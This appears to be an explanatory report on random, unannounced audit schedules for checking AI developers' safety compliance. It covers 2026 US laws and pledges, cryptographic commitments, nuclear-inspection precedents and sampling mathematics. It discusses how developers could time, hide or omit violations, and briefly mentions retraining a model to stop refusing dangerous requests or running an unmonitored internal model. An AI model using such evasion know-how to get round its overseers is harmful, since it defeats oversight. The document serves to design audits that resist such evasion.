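# Random audit schedules for checking AI developers' compliance, and how to protect them from collusion

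## Who checks AI developers, and why the timing of checks matters

In an AI audit, an outside body examines whether a company that builds AI models obeys the law and keeps its own safety promises. Such audits are new. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require one every year. In September California passed laws to register and accredit AI auditors, and in December six technology companies agreed with the White House on a deadline for each to hire an external auditor. These arrangements cover who may audit and, in part, what the auditor must report. They do much less to settle when the auditor visits and which of the company's models, buildings and records the auditor examines.

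A random audit schedule is one way to settle that. It is a list of times, places and items to check, which the parties draw by lot under rules that stop any of them from rigging or predicting the draw.

### The parties, and what they check against

The developer is the company that trains or deploys the models. The auditor is an outside body that checks the developer's claims using non-public information. This access distinguishes the auditor from other critics, who can test a public chatbot but can't examine an unreleased model or a training log. The regulator is the public body that receives the results and can act on them. In Illinois, one agency, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, collects reports, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.

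Checks also depend on operators, meaning anyone who runs something the check relies on. Examples are the owner of a data centre, a service that publishes random numbers, and a service that reruns part of a computation to see whether the developer's log of it is accurate. Operators are easy to overlook, but some are well placed to warn a developer about a surprise visit. Someone at the data centre has to let the inspectors in, for instance, and may know about the visit before the developer does.

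Collusion is secret cooperation between parties who must be independent for the check to work. It can be as simple as a guard phoning the developer the evening before an inspection, or an auditor quietly letting the client pick the week of the audit.

Auditors can hold a developer to laws, the safety frameworks that developers publish about themselves, and voluntary pledges. These categories can overlap. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds at which they treat a model as dangerous, how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation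 and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes a developer's published commitments close to legal duties in Illinois, while pledges made to the White House have no such statute behind them.

### What a foreseeable audit shows

Suppose a developer has promised to run monitoring software over everything its staff do with an unreleased model. The monitoring uses computing power and slows research. If the auditor comes in the second week of March every year, the developer can run the software in March and switch it off in April. The auditor will accurately report that the software was running, and the developer won't have to forge anything.

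Most cases are probably milder than that. A team that expects auditors tidies its logs, puts off risky experiments until they have gone and makes sure the people who know the procedures are in the office. None of this is fraud, but it biases the result in the same direction, because the auditor measures how the developer behaves when it expects an audit.

The timing of a check matters more when the developer can easily stage what is being examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far for outside checks on the most advanced developers, lists several ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. One is "configuration drift", in which the developer loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users' requests to another model after the auditor has tested the system, perhaps only at certain times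 of day. Another is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-behaved product but not a riskier internal one. The paper treats these mainly as honest mistakes. But a developer can change a filter setting in minutes and change it back as quickly, so it could also do this deliberately for an audit. Faking a governance structure would be much harder, because the developer would have to invent a safety committee with two years of minutes and staff who remember the meetings. An announced annual visit may therefore work quite well for checking governance structures.

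There are reasonable objections to relying heavily on surprise. One is that announcing audits does some good. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who anticipates independent review may invest earlier in safeguards. That seems right, though a random schedule keeps most of the benefit, because the developer still knows that audits will come, but not when. A stronger objection is that continuous automated monitoring would make the audit date irrelevant, since it leaves no unwatched days to exploit. This is true for the systems it covers, but it covers only those that someone has connected to it. Someone also has to check that the monitoring works as described, preferably at a time the developer did not choose. Unannounced audits also take up staff time, may fall when the one engineer who understands the logging is on holiday, and create a security risk by bringing strangers at short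 notice into a building that holds valuable model weights. These problems are a reason to limit the number of unannounced checks and design them carefully, but they don't seem to be a reason to avoid such checks altogether.

As of December 2025, most outside assessments of AI developers were one-off snapshots, usually done under confidential contracts, according to a survey of practice by Brundage and colleagues. The survey also found that when an assessment involves non-public information, the developer can substantially influence when it happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

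### Four properties of a good schedule

Once the parties agree to some surprise checks, somebody has to choose the dates, and that choice can go wrong in several ways. A schedule should therefore have four properties.

No party can control the timing of audits on a random schedule. If the auditor picks the dates, it can favor a developer it is friendly with by choosing convenient ones. A hostile regulator with the same power can send inspectors during every product launch, and the developer will be unable to prove that the timing was deliberate.

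A random audit schedule is one that the audited developer cannot foresee. Keeping the dates secret is not enough, because a developer can also deduce them from the rules. If a developer knows there will be exactly one visit each quarter, and the visit comes on 9 January, it knows there won't be another until at least April.

Outsiders can verify afterwards that the selection was random. Customers, rival developers, legislators and perhaps other governments will want to know this, and the auditor's assurance is weak evidence because the auditor is one of the parties who might have cheated.

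No party should be able to block the random draw that sets the audit schedule, but any party can if the draw needs everyone's cooperation. A developer that dislikes the way a draw is going may stop answering messages, and a data centre may claim on the morning of the visit that its visitor system is down.

Familiar methods of choosing dates tend to meet some of these requirements but not others. If an auditor picks days in her head, they are hard to predict, but no one can verify how she chose them. If a rule published today sets the calendar from next Saturday's national lottery numbers, the dates are hard to manipulate and easy to verify, but anyone, including the developer, can work out the whole year's visits on Saturday night. It is hard to keep a date secret before the visit and also prove afterward that it was chosen properly, but cryptography has a tool that does both with little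 computation.

### Hash, commitment and seed

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function turns any data, whether a single word or a year of logs, into a string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Even a small change to the data produces an unrelated fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its fingerprint, or to find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

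A commitment is a published value that binds its author to a hidden choice until the author reveals it. A seed is the random number that a published rule uses to compute the schedule. The following example shows how the three fit together.

An auditor plans to visit a developer in one month of the coming year. She will choose the month by a public rule, which is to divide a seed by 12, take the remainder, and count forward from January, with January as 0. In December she draws the seed 4217. Since 12 × 351 = 4212, the remainder is 5, and the visit falls in June. She now wants to commit to June without revealing it. If she published the hash of 4217 alone, the developer could hash all ten thousand numbers of up to four digits in about a second and see which one matches. So she adds a long random string to the seed, hashes the two together, and publishes the result as her commitment. After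 the June visit, she publishes the seed and the string. Anyone can then hash them, compare the result with the value from December, and redo the division to confirm that she had settled on June before the year began.

In practice, a single longer seed and a somewhat more complex rule can generate a whole schedule of days, sites and log files in much the same way.

The auditor's commitment stops her from changing the month later, but it doesn't constrain how she chose it. She drew the seed alone, so she could have kept drawing until she got a month that suited her client, and she could have told the client the month in December. She could also refuse to reveal the seed, in which case nobody can check anything. The example provides secrecy and proof if the auditor is discreet and cooperative, but it doesn't prevent steering or blocking. Preventing those requires more than one party to contribute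 to the seed.

### Laws, bills and pledges in December 2026

Most regulation of advanced AI so far relies on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and portions of the European Union's AI Act as laws that broadly require developers to assess their own risks and publish or report what they find. It contrasts them with the Illinois statute, which adds verification by someone other than the developer.

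That statute, passed as SB 315 and signed by the governor on 6 July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets that definition, whichever is later, the company must retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer selects and pays the auditor, within some limits on conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls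 and set out the audit's methodology. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The Act has no provision on random or unannounced audits. It sets the frequency of audits at once a year and lets the developer and the auditor choose the date, the amount of warning and what to examine.

The Act doesn't forbid randomness either, and a willing auditor or developer could add some. Audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards and "best practices", which leaves an auditor room to draw samples at random and explain this in the report's methodology section. A developer could also write a random schedule into its own framework, which the Attorney General could then enforce, because the Act penalises developers that fail to comply with their frameworks. This commitment would be fairly weak, since the developer can modify its framework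 as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Accounts differ on whether Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. A summary on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' briefings, says it is. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York's law also requires an independent audit, but only once, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. On either account, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires recurring audits, so it is the only one whose audits could follow a schedule.

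California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, listed as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a register of auditors. According to a guide to both laws on Mondaq (2026), nobody may conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering from 1 January 2029, and auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which a state agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and the software industry association BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that made this clear. SB 813 does offer an incentive. If someone sues a company over harm that its model caused, the fact that the company had an audit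 under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Mondaq guide covers registration, independence, record-keeping and the contents of reports, but mentions no rule on the timing of audits or on notice. Such a rule would have little to apply to while the audits remain voluntary.

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up their implementation. As enacted, SB 813 gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to carry out its duties under the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The order moves the deadline for the verification organizations' criteria up to 1 May 2027. The register of auditors is also due in 2027, although Mondaq gives the date as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

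The order also told the agency to consult national experts and to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures. One is independent verification of developers' frameworks and risk assessments. Another is to embed verification organizations' staff on site at the developers. Embedding would change the timing problem but not remove it. A developer cannot prepare for the arrival of someone already on site, but it can learn that person's habits. If the evaluator reads the same dashboard every Monday, the developer will focus on keeping that dashboard in order for Mondays. An embedded evaluator would therefore benefit from a random daily list of what to check nearly as much as a visiting auditor would benefit from random dates. Daily contact also creates a risk that evaluators will share information with the developer's staff.

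According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models fully includes misuse, unintended model behaviour and information security, and partly includes social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, whereas the Californian and New York laws fully include only information security. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it. The request must state its purpose and reasons and set a period for the developer to comply, so the developer gets notice that a surprise inspection would not give.

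A federal law could displace some of the state rules. If Congress passed a bill such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of compliance with its own statute, but only if the federal law required third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. The Illinois statute's conditions for this substitution do not include surprise audits.

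The White House Accord is a voluntary pledge that AI companies signed in September 2026. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates (CNA 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce a process for internal controls by then, including controls meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others. The milestones that CNA lists cover hiring the auditor and setting up controls, but not when the auditor will check anything or how much warning it will give. Since the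 companies are negotiating terms with auditors now, a clause on random timing would be easier to include now than to add later.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be anything from three weeks of access to a chatbot to permanent surveillance of a data centre. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between audits. At each higher level, the auditor verifies more things directly instead of taking the developer's word for them.

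At AAL-1, the auditor works mostly from outside the model, sending inputs and reading outputs, with access to a limited set of internal documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of how the developer allocated its computing power. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments and repeats a sample of the developer's own tests. At AAL-3, the auditor has full access to all models, monitors the developer continuously over several years, and has the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the developer is actively trying to deceive the auditor, and is intended for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

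| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems or training runs |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
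| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures. The dates for the two upper levels assume that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out assessments of this kind, so they have first-hand knowledge but also some interest in the demand for audits. The authors recommend AAL-1 as a floor for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time of writing,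 and AAL-4 infeasible.

In this scheme, unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, alongside measures such as destructive testing of chips for signs of tampering, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. The paper also mentions random sampling of logs as a safeguard for the highest levels of assurance. This placement makes sense because AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception, but it is a little unfortunate because it ties a cheap measure to expensive ones, some of which haven't been invented yet. An auditor needs a contract that allows unannounced visits and random log sampling, and a fair way to choose the dates and files, but doesn't need new hardware.

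AAL-2 would probably gain the most from random selection. An auditor at that level examines samples and has to assume that they are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor has little reason to think the samples are representative if the developer influenced or guessed which ones would be chosen. Drawing them at random from a complete list, after the developer has handed over the records, justifies that assumption statistically and lets the auditor calculate the chance of missing a violation of a given size.

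According to the authors, an AAL-3 audit cannot detect multiparty collusion even with years of monitoring and full access, and it relies on at least one auditor being honest and competent. A random schedule doesn't detect collusion either, but it can make collusion less useful, because a corrupt auditor cannot pass on a date she doesn't know. It can also increase the number of people who would have to collude to influence the draw. But the draw can only select from a list that the developer usually writes, so a data centre the developer never declared will not come up, however fair the draw.

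## Fixing the list of what can be checked before the draw

Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 logs of its training runs, and 50 of them contain something it wants to hide. An auditor draws 20 at random, so on average the sample includes one of the bad logs. If the auditor then sends the developer the 20 file numbers and waits a week for the files, the developer can rewrite the bad log before handing them over. It has forged one log instead of 50, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the other 980 are probably fine too.

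To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the contents of all 1,000 logs before anyone knows which 20 will be drawn. It can still lie, but it has to either forge all 50 in advance or leave them unaltered and hope that none are drawn.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions for judging all of a plant's material from a random sample. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare what each item contains before knowing which ones the inspectors will verify, and must not alter an item between learning of its selection and the check.

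### The nuclear mailbox

These conditions are hard to meet at a factory because material keeps moving. An inspector who visits once a month sees only what is on the floor that day and misses anything that arrived and left between visits. In 1984, two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed a solution, which inspectors call the mailbox.

Every day, the plant operator enters what it has received, produced and shipped into a tamper-resistant computer, called a mailbox, and cannot change the entries afterwards. It also agrees to keep each item on site for a fixed holding time before using or shipping it. The inspectors pick their visits at random from a set of possible dates. When they arrive, they read the mailbox, work out which items should be in the building, and measure a random sample of them to see whether the contents match the entries.

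When the operator makes an entry, it doesn't know whether inspectors will come before the holding time runs out. Every false entry therefore carries some risk of being caught, and the inspectors can draw conclusions about material that left the plant even if they never saw it.

The IAEA tried this from March to August 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into reactors. The mailbox was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box with its keyboard, so staff could only feed in floppy disks through a slot. They also faxed the same data to the IAEA in Vienna, so the inspectors had a copy that nobody at the plant could alter. The mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions, covering about 1,000 assemblies. Each entry marked an item's "birth" (production or arrival), "death" (packing or use) or shipment, or a correction to its accounts.

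Inspectors made eight unannounced visits. On a typical visit, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies on site, of which about 24 were still within their holding time. The inspectors took about three hours after arrival to identify those 24 by their tags. They then tested about three with a gamma-ray check and about two with a more precise neutron measurement.

The computer and the visits worked well, but the holding times did not. The plan was to hold assemblies for seven days until June and four days after that. Fishbone and colleagues report that the plant did not keep to these minimums, because it needed to get on with production. About 20% of the assemblies it packed had been at the plant for four days or fewer. An assembly that leaves early is less likely to be there when an inspector visits, and a dishonest operator would make sure that the false items left early.

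The trial tested procedures at a cooperative plant, so it is good evidence that a busy factory can run a mailbox but much weaker evidence that a mailbox catches cheats.

Two other trials help show which parts matter. In *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, Sanborn and Lu describe an earlier trial at a General Electric fuel plant. Inspectors came on two hours' notice, but the IAEA could not meet its goal of verifying all the material flowing through, evidently in part because the plant had no mailbox. At a Swedish plant in 1995 and 1996, the operator declared each coming week's activity in advance and opened almost all its material to checks, so material leaving early was not a problem. But the operator could have swapped material between batches, and the inspectors lacked the resources to test enough material.

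### How long to hold things

A longer holding time exposes each item to more possible inspection dates, so inspectors can come less often. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated combinations of holding time and inspection frequency for a uranium enrichment plant, each aimed at a 50% chance of detecting a significant diversion. The operator would have to hold material for 32 days with six inspections a year, 20 days with 10, 14 days with 14, and 11 days with 18. The researchers thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would be bearable for both sides.

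However often inspections take place, the holding time has to be at least as long as the longest gap between possible inspection dates. If inspectors never come at weekends, they will miss anything that arrives on Friday night and leaves before Monday morning.

Holding times are in one respect easier for AI developers than for fuel plants, because a developer can save a copy of a model and carry on training the original, whereas a plant can't ship an assembly and also keep it. Holding times therefore require developers to have more storage but don't interrupt production. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving a copy every hour for 90 days would take about 4.3 petabytes. That is a lot of storage, but probably not a serious burden for a company that trains such models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on how states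 could check each other's AI development, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge the cost of data storage to be small and worry more about confidentiality, especially of users' conversations.

Deleting logs after 90 days would be too soon for an annual audit, because the auditor could see at most a quarter of the year. The developer could keep everything until the audit is over, or the auditor could draw records throughout the year and have the developer set those aside before deleting the rest. The second option is better for sensitive user data because it allows earlier deletion. But Baker and colleagues point out that a developer that can fool today's tests may hesitate if its records are kept long enough for auditors to run better tests on them later.

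### What an AI developer would declare

Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare the large computing clusters they own and details of how they use them, including model weights, training code, data and intermediate results. Declarations of use are far more sensitive than declarations of ownership because they contain the company's main trade secrets. For a company-wide audit, the list also needs to include the less visible parts of what Brundage and colleagues call the developer's portfolio, such as internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for one customer.

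An AI mailbox could record these much as Westinghouse recorded its assemblies, with a dated entry whenever something begins, changes or ends.

| Item | What the developer enters | What it keeps for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Start and end, purpose, clusters used, hashes of code and data | Code, data records and training logs |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Time, training run it came from, hash of the weights | The weights |
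| Deployed configuration | Model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and routing rules, with a new entry at each change | Settings files and change history |
| Internal deployment | Which staff or automated systems use the model, and with what permissions and monitoring | Access and monitoring logs |
| Chip use | Number of chips at each site, and what each group ran or when it was idle | Job-scheduling and power records |

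A series of checkpoints is especially useful because the auditor can examine how a model developed as well as its final state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) credits this idea, under the name "training transcripts", to a 2023 paper by Shavit.

Some things leave no copy to keep, such as whether a filter was on. A settings file shows which filter the developer meant to run, but only a log or a test of the live system shows whether it was running. The longer someone waits to submit a log entry, the more time they have to tidy it. At Westinghouse, about 80% of the entries for assemblies were submitted within a day, and most of the rest were delayed only by a weekend. Software at an AI developer could and should make most entries within minutes of the event.

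### Binding a whole list with one hash

A developer won't want to publish thousands of such records, or give the auditor copies before it has to. With a Merkle tree, it can keep the records private and publish a single hash that commits it to all of them.

For example, suppose a developer has four records: a training log (A), a checkpoint (B), a chatbot's settings (C) and a day's chip use (D). The developer hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B end to end and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins the two new hashes and hashes the result.

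```
            root
           /    \
        hAB      hCD
        /  \     /  \
      hA   hB  hC   hD
```

The developer publishes only the top hash, called the root. If the draw selects C, the developer gives the auditor C and two hashes, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C to get hC, joins it to hD and hashes the pair to get hCD, then joins hAB to hCD and hashes again. If the result equals the published root, C is exactly the record the developer had when it published the root. The auditor learns nothing about A, B or D from the two hashes.

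Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so opening one record out of a million takes about 20 hashes.

A few details matter in practice:

- The developer should add a long random string to each record before hashing it, as the auditor did with her seed, so that nobody can guess a short record such as a count of chips.
- It has to publish the number of records with the root and keep them in a fixed order, so that everyone agrees which record is number 3.
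- It should post each root where everyone can see it. A developer that sends its roots privately could give the auditor one version and the regulator another.

The root does not prevent a developer from losing a file. If the draw picks C and the developer reports a disk failure, the auditor has a hash and nothing to compare it with. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires a financial auditor to consider whether the conclusion would change if the missing item were wrong. If it would, the auditor must look for other evidence and consider what the loss suggests about fraud and the honesty of management. An AI audit could go further and count any missing record as a failed check, which would remove the incentive to lose one.

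A developer could also pad the list. If it splits its harmless work into 10,000 tiny entries and lists its one risky run as a single entry, a draw that treats all entries alike will rarely pick the risky run. Weighting the draw by chip-hours removes most of the benefit of padding, because a run that uses a thousand times as many chip-hours is then a thousand times as likely to be drawn. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should also examine the most important items individually and sample only from the rest. For an AI developer, the most important items would probably include its largest training runs and its most capable internal models.

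### What the developer left off the list

All of this binds the developer only to the records it chose to include. If it trained a fifth model and never entered it, the root is still valid, every record opens correctly and the auditor finds nothing wrong. A larger sample doesn't help, because even an auditor who checks all four records learns nothing about the fifth model.

This is a familiar problem in accounting. The PCAOB standard states that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from another source that would include them. For instance, to find bills that a company left out of its accounts, the auditor can sample payments the company made afterwards.

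According to Boyer and colleagues, the approach to uranium enrichment plants that governments agreed in 1983 did not address uranium that the operator never declared, and the IAEA took up the timely detection of the resulting extra production in earnest only in 2005. They proposed inspecting places as well as listed items, since even an undeclared cylinder of uranium has to be connected somewhere in the plant. The operator would declare which cylinder was connected at which point, and inspectors would turn up at random to look at the connection points. Cameras would show whether anyone removed a cylinder before the inspectors reached it.

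An AI auditor can do something similar by drawing a group of chips and an hour, and asking what those chips ran during that hour. A secret training run won't be on the list of training runs, but it has to use some chips for some hours, and the developer can't remove those hours from the calendar.

Compute accounting extends this to the whole data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer can show that its declared work and any idle time add up to everything its chips could have done. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the developer can explain 6.9 million. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the 10^26 at which the Illinois audit law begins to apply. That is too little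 to train a model of that size, but it equals more than 400 chips running all month, enough to retrain an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests or to run an internal model that nobody monitors.

The sums also depend on knowing how much of their capacity the chips used. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's useful output can range from below 1% of its maximum to around 90%, and that no simple measurement reveals it. A developer could hide other work by exaggerating how much computation its declared runs needed or how many times it repeated them. Some violations, such as switching off a safety filter, use almost no computing power and would not show up in any total.

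Compute accounting can't find a data centre that the developer never declared, so the auditor also needs records from someone else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. An auditor of a single company could do a modest version of this by comparing chip makers' delivery records and cloud companies' bills with the sites on the developer's list. These records would miss smuggled chips and chips that the developer bought or rented through a company unknown to the auditor. They also wouldn't show what the chips were used for. Suppliers may be reluctant to share records that could embarrass one of their largest customers.

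Staff can tell an auditor about work that leaves no invoice. The auditor can ask engineers which models they worked on last month and compare the answers with the list. Ideally, the auditor picks the engineers at random from the payroll, so that the developer can't offer a few it has prepared. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Both are probably right about different cases. A developer hiding a major training run has to keep many people quiet for months, but one engineer can loosen a filter in an afternoon without telling anyone.

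A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is therefore about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. If the auditor would find 95% of false entries but only 10% of omissions, a rational cheater will leave things out, and money spent on opening more records is mostly wasted.

The rules can at least penalize developers for leaving models or sites off the list. A developer that only has to add a missing model when someone finds it risks nothing by leaving it off. If any undeclared model or site above a stated size is itself a violation, even if it turns out to be harmless, the auditor doesn't have to prove what the developer was using it for.

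## Setting how often to inspect and how much to sample

A penalty for hiding something deters a developer only if the developer thinks it may be caught. The chance of being caught depends on how many records the auditor opens and how many days she visits. Both cost money, so somebody has to decide how much checking is enough.

### How many records to open

Suppose a developer has declared 1,000 training runs and falsified the records of 10. The auditor samples 100 of the runs at random without replacement, meaning the auditor never draws the same run twice.

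The easiest way to find her chance of success is to work out the chance that she misses all 10. One falsified record escapes if it is among the 900 she leaves undrawn, which has a chance of 900/1,000. If it escapes, 899 undrawn places remain for the other 999 records, so the next one escapes with a chance of 899/999. Carrying on through all 10 gives

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

She therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. In general, if D of N records are false and she draws n, the chance is

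P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

To calculate the sample size needed for a target chance of detection, Boyer and colleagues use a shortcut from the IAEA: n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the inspector's acceptable chance of missing everything. For this developer, a 50% chance of detection requires sampling 67 records, 90% requires 206 and 95% requires 259.

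These numbers depend heavily on D, because random sampling is much better at finding repeated falsification than a single instance. If the developer falsified only one record, drawing 100 gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require drawing 950.

Nuclear inspectors can calculate D. The IAEA has set a threshold for how much uranium matters (for low-enriched uranium, an amount containing 75 kg of the isotope U-235), and dividing that by the amount in an average cylinder gives the number of cylinders a cheating operator would have to falsify. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of this threshold. For some violations D is probably one, since a single unmonitored model could do serious harm, so the most capable models still need individual checks.

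The 65% also applies only to declared runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an earlier nuclear inspection system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### How many days to visit

Some violations leave no reliable record, so the auditor sees them only if she is there while they are going on. Suppose a violation lasts T days out of a possible T0, and she visits on r days, each drawn at random. One visit misses it with a chance of 1 − T/T0, and all r visits miss it with that chance multiplied by itself r times. So

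P = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven apply this to an enrichment plant whose operator has understated its capacity by 20% and uses the difference to make undeclared uranium. The operator would need 19 days to make a significant amount. It would not try this during the annual stocktaking, a 14-day period when it knows inspectors will be present, which leaves 351 days. Each random visit therefore has a 5.4% chance of falling on one of the 19 days. Inspectors need 13 visits for at least an even chance of detection, since 12 give a 49% chance and 13 give 51%.

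The same formula gives very different answers for violations of other lengths:

| Violation lasts | Visits for a 50% chance | Visits for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 35 | 115 |
| 19 days | 13 | 42 |
| 90 days | 3 | 8 |

Boyer and colleagues point out that a plant that diverts less of its capacity is easier to catch because it has to keep going for longer. Similarly, a developer that trains a secret model on a few hundred chips instead of a few thousand has to train for longer, which makes it easier to catch. But if a developer switches off a safety filter for one day, 13 visits would have less than a 4% chance of coinciding with that day. The auditor has a much better chance of catching such a short violation if, instead of relying on surprise visits, she samples log entries that the systems wrote at the time, as in the mailbox.

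### Inspections that miss what is there

Both calculations assume that an auditor who looks at a false record, or arrives on a bad day, will notice. If she notices only with probability q, the formula for visits becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q × T/T0)^r

When q is one half, the 13 visits to the enrichment plant give a 30% chance of detection instead of 51%, and the inspectors need 26 visits to raise it back to about 50%.

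The same thing happens when inspectors sample objects. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) works out how spacecraft could check the 7,852 Starlink satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. Inspecting a random tenth of them gives a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads. Perfect detectors would raise that to 41%, and detectors that miss one warhead in ten would roughly account for the gap.

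More visits make up for misses only if the misses are independent, as when a tired auditor skips a line that she would have caught on another day. If her software can't read a certain kind of log, she will miss the problem however many times she visits. Changing the method or the team helps more in that case. An audit firm can estimate q by planting known faults in practice records and counting how many its staff find, although a determined developer will hide problems better than the colleagues who plant the faults.

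### How high the chance has to be

Whether 50% is enough depends on what the developer gains by cheating and what it loses if the auditor catches it.

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the arms-control talks of the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, which studies an inspector with limited resources facing someone who may want to break the rules. Neither side has a best fixed plan, because the other can exploit whatever it is certain to do. If the developer always complies, the auditor can save money by not inspecting. But if she never inspects, the developer does better by cheating. She should then inspect, which makes complying the developer's better choice again.

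The only stable outcome is for the auditor and the developer both to act at random, each with probabilities that the other cannot exploit. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows how this works with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Paying the fare and risking the fine cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, inspectors should check one passenger in 20.

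The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. If a check costs €1 and the fine is €60, one passenger in 60 travels free. The fare doesn't affect this share. If more people dodged, extra checks would bring in more in fines than they cost, so the company would add some, and if fewer did, it would cut back.

At that point fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost, even though the city was checking roughly as often as the rule prescribes. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

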